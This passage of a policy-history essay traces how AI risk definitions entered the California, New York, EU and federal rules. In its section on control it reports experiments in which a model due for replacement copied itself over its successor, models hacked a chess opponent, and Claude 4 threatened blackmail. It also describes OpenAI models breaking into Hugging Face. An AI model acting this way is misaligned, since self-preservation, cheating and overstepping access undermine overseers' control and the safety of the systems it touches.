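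The Seoul summit probably did more to spread safety frameworks than to create them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, both before the summit. Microsoft and Meta published theirs in early 2025, close to the summit's deadline. All four companies already had frameworks when Wiener turned SB 53 into a frontier safety bill in July 2025, so a legal duty to have one would not have surprised them.

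The European Union's AI Act went further because it is binding. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. To help developers comply, the European Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have a safety framework and to report on each model and any serious incidents. They must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

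The resemblance to SB 53 is close, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "draws inspiration" from the AI Act as well as from SB 1047 and the working group's report. The best evidence that companies saw the rules as overlapping is a letter from OpenAI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, asked Newsom on 11 August 2025 to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* quotes the letter. The overlap made the law cheaper to obey, which may have weakened opposition to it.

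The dates limit how much European influence can explain. Wiener amended his bill two days before the final code appeared, although he could have read its public drafts. Biden's definition is older than both the code and the Seoul commitments. California also departed from the code by keeping 10^26 instead of 10^25, leaving out manipulation, and setting minimum numbers of deaths and dollars of damage. The bill's drafters may have borrowed the structure of the duties from abroad, but they took the definition mostly from American texts.

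Foreign rules are an even weaker explanation for federal policy. The administration had told CAISI to resist burdensome foreign regulation and was unlikely to copy it openly. When officials returned to frontier models in 2026, they chose a secret cyber threshold unlike anything in the European code.

### What the dates show about events

The alarm over Mythos cannot explain California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Hochul had signed both versions of the RAISE Act by the end of March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos in April.

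The evidence that events helped some framings last is much stronger at the White House. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned an international summit in India against a focus on "safety and speculative risks". That month the White House also fought a Republican bill in Utah that mostly mirrored SB 53, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. After the Mythos announcement, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to the model. Officials were worried about its hacking ability, and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and new customers. They had no legal authority for the request and no threshold to apply. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing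 regime".

Sacks's departure was another change that spring, besides Mythos. He reportedly led the opposition to the Utah bill, and had left his post as AI adviser by the time Trump signed the June order. But he still had enough influence to help stop the first signing, so his departure alone is unlikely to explain the new policy.

The content of the federal texts also follows events closely. After Mythos, Trump signed an order about models that are good at hacking. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he and six companies signed an accord against models that hack in unintended ways. An administration working from a general theory of AI risk would probably have covered both risks from the start.

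This explanation fits biological weapons less well. No known attack had depended on a frontier model, yet biological risks stayed in the Action Plan, CAISI's tests, the state laws and the Accord. The evidence came from experiments. The Assembly committee cited an MIT exercise in which students without specialist training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them, though this is well short of making a weapon.

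If laboratory findings count as events, they may also have influenced SB 53's clause on control. SB 1047 had not listed evasion of control as a critical harm, but by September 2025 the committee could cite several new experiments. One model due for replacement had copied itself over its successor, others had tried to hack an opponent to avoid losing at chess, and Claude 4 had threatened to blackmail an engineer in an invented scenario. The committee acknowledged that experts still disagreed considerably about the risk. The experiments can't explain why Biden's order had included evasion of control two years earlier.

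### A precise definition that failed

A precise definition is not enough to make a framing last, as the case of fairness shows. American law defined unintentional discrimination decades before anyone wrote about frontier models. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer could break civil rights law, even without intending to discriminate, by using a test that excluded Black applicants and had no proven connection to the job. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". In 1978 federal agencies added a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate is usually evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

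Suppose hiring software accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The ratio is

0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60,

which is below 0.80, so the employer would have to look more closely. This calculation is far easier than estimating whether a model could contribute to 50 deaths, and companies and courts had used it for almost half a century.

The administration abandoned the disparate-impact framing despite its precision. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the budget office dropped the comparison between groups from its AI memorandum. Precision may have made the framing easier to attack, because opponents could identify exactly which requirement to remove.

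Two other differences between the fairness and catastrophic framings seem to have mattered more than the quality of the definition. The president's party strongly opposed the fairness framing but had no settled view of the catastrophic one. Fairness laws also affected far more businesses than SB 53, which applied to a few companies that had mostly accepted its main duties. A ready-made definition was therefore useful only when the cost was low and officials already wanted to act, or at least did not mind. SB 1047 supports this conclusion, since its duties were expensive and it was vetoed despite its definition.

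A ready-made text is not always necessary either. Trump's advisers created a new category of "covered frontier models" within two months of Mythos. Having a ready-made text seems to have made the most difference in the details, such as the 10^26 figure and the inclusion of loss of control.

### Would officials have reached the same definitions anyway?

The weapons and cyberattack framings probably lasted because the government was already concerned about both dangers. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, and Congress made computer hacking a federal crime in the 1980s. National security officials had long grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers together. The 2025 Action Plan added explosives, which gives the standard list in emergency planning, "CBRNE". Officials evidently had their own vocabulary for these dangers and didn't depend on AI researchers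 for it.

People outside the AI safety movement had also found that AI could help design chemical weapons. In 2022, scientists who used AI to discover drugs changed their system to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. According to the Assembly committee, the system produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in under six hours. Any official responsible for chemical weapons would have understood the danger.

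A threshold based on computing power is also less original than it looks. For decades the Commerce Department had used measures of computing performance to decide which computers needed an export licence, and it might well have thought of a similar rule for AI. But those rules covered hardware that a foreign military could use. Before Biden's order, *Frontier AI Regulation* had gone further by treating a training run above a set number of total operations as a sign that the finished model might be dangerous.

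The broader idea that the law should apply to the most capable general-purpose models was also less obvious. American regulators usually regulate products according to their use, as they do with drugs, cars and loans. Without that idea, they might have written separate rules for AI in medicine, banking and transport, and never treated frontier developers as a category.

Loss of control is the clearest example of a framing that officials were unlikely to develop on their own. The clause in Biden's order matches the researchers' paper so closely that it is unlikely to have been written independently. Afterwards, the White House left the danger out of its own lists until an incident forced it to respond. Hawley and Blumenthal are a partial counterexample, but by September 2025 they could draw on two years of other people's drafting.

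The origins of SB 1047 support the same answer. Wiener told Lawfare that the bill grew out of conversations with people worried about relying on "non-binding pledges" from AI laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a sympathetic blog post, cites a New York Times report that he got the idea at evening discussions about AI in San Francisco. It also credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. Without them, California might have had no bill in 2024 and no working group or text to build on in 2025.

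The Hugging Face break-in would probably have led officials to some notion of loss of control in 2026, regardless of who had written about it earlier. That incident was reason enough, without any theory of deceptive AI, for the Accord to promise that models will not "access technical systems in unintended ways." The researchers may therefore have mainly affected when loss of control entered official texts. It appeared in a federal text almost three years before the break-in and in a state law ten months before it. If so, people who write definitions early can't ensure that a government adopts them, but they can affect what is already law when something goes wrong.

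### The "normal technology" objection

Some critics think the framing was mistaken from the start. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) argues that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. It distinguishes advances in AI methods from useful applications, and applications from their adoption. People and organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so rapid improvement in models doesn't bring equally rapid change in the world.

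"AI as Normal Technology" objects to the misuse framing because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email may be marketing or part of a fraud, depending on who sends it and what it links to. The paper recommends putting most defences elsewhere, in email filters, software security and the screening of DNA orders. On loss of control, it describes catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and argues that familiar methods, such as limited access, monitoring and fail-safes, should contain AI systems. It favours resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, over policies that try to keep powerful models in a few hands, which it warns would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

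If they are right, the frontier model is a poor target for law and the state definitions focus on the wrong thing. Their argument counts less against SB 53's remedies, because most of the law requires disclosure, and they support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems as a way to learn more about the risks.

The events of 2026 don't settle the argument. The Hugging Face break-in challenges the view that loss of control is mostly hypothetical. But a defender of the normal technology view could call it an ordinary computer security failure, in which OpenAI ran a hacking test on a system with an unpatched route to the internet. Mythos is similarly ambiguous. The model's abilities alarmed the government, but Anthropic responded by letting defenders find and fix flaws first, which is a form of resilience, though it also depended on restricting access.

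The survival of a definition doesn't show which of these views is right. Legislators who copied California's text did not test it again, and companies had reasons to accept it whether or not it was accurate. The federal consensus on paperwork also lasted for decades before Congress and the White House concluded that it had been wrong. The decline of the fairness framing is equally poor evidence that AI systems don't discriminate.

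Incidents are better evidence because they can be compared with the definition. The Hugging Face break-in involved two of the dangers on California's list but fell far short of the minimum harm, so Mowshowitz argues that the thresholds are too high. The incident supports the list of dangers more than it supports the thresholds. There has been no comparable case involving biological weapons, which could mean that the precautions worked, that the danger was exaggerated, or that nobody capable has tried yet.
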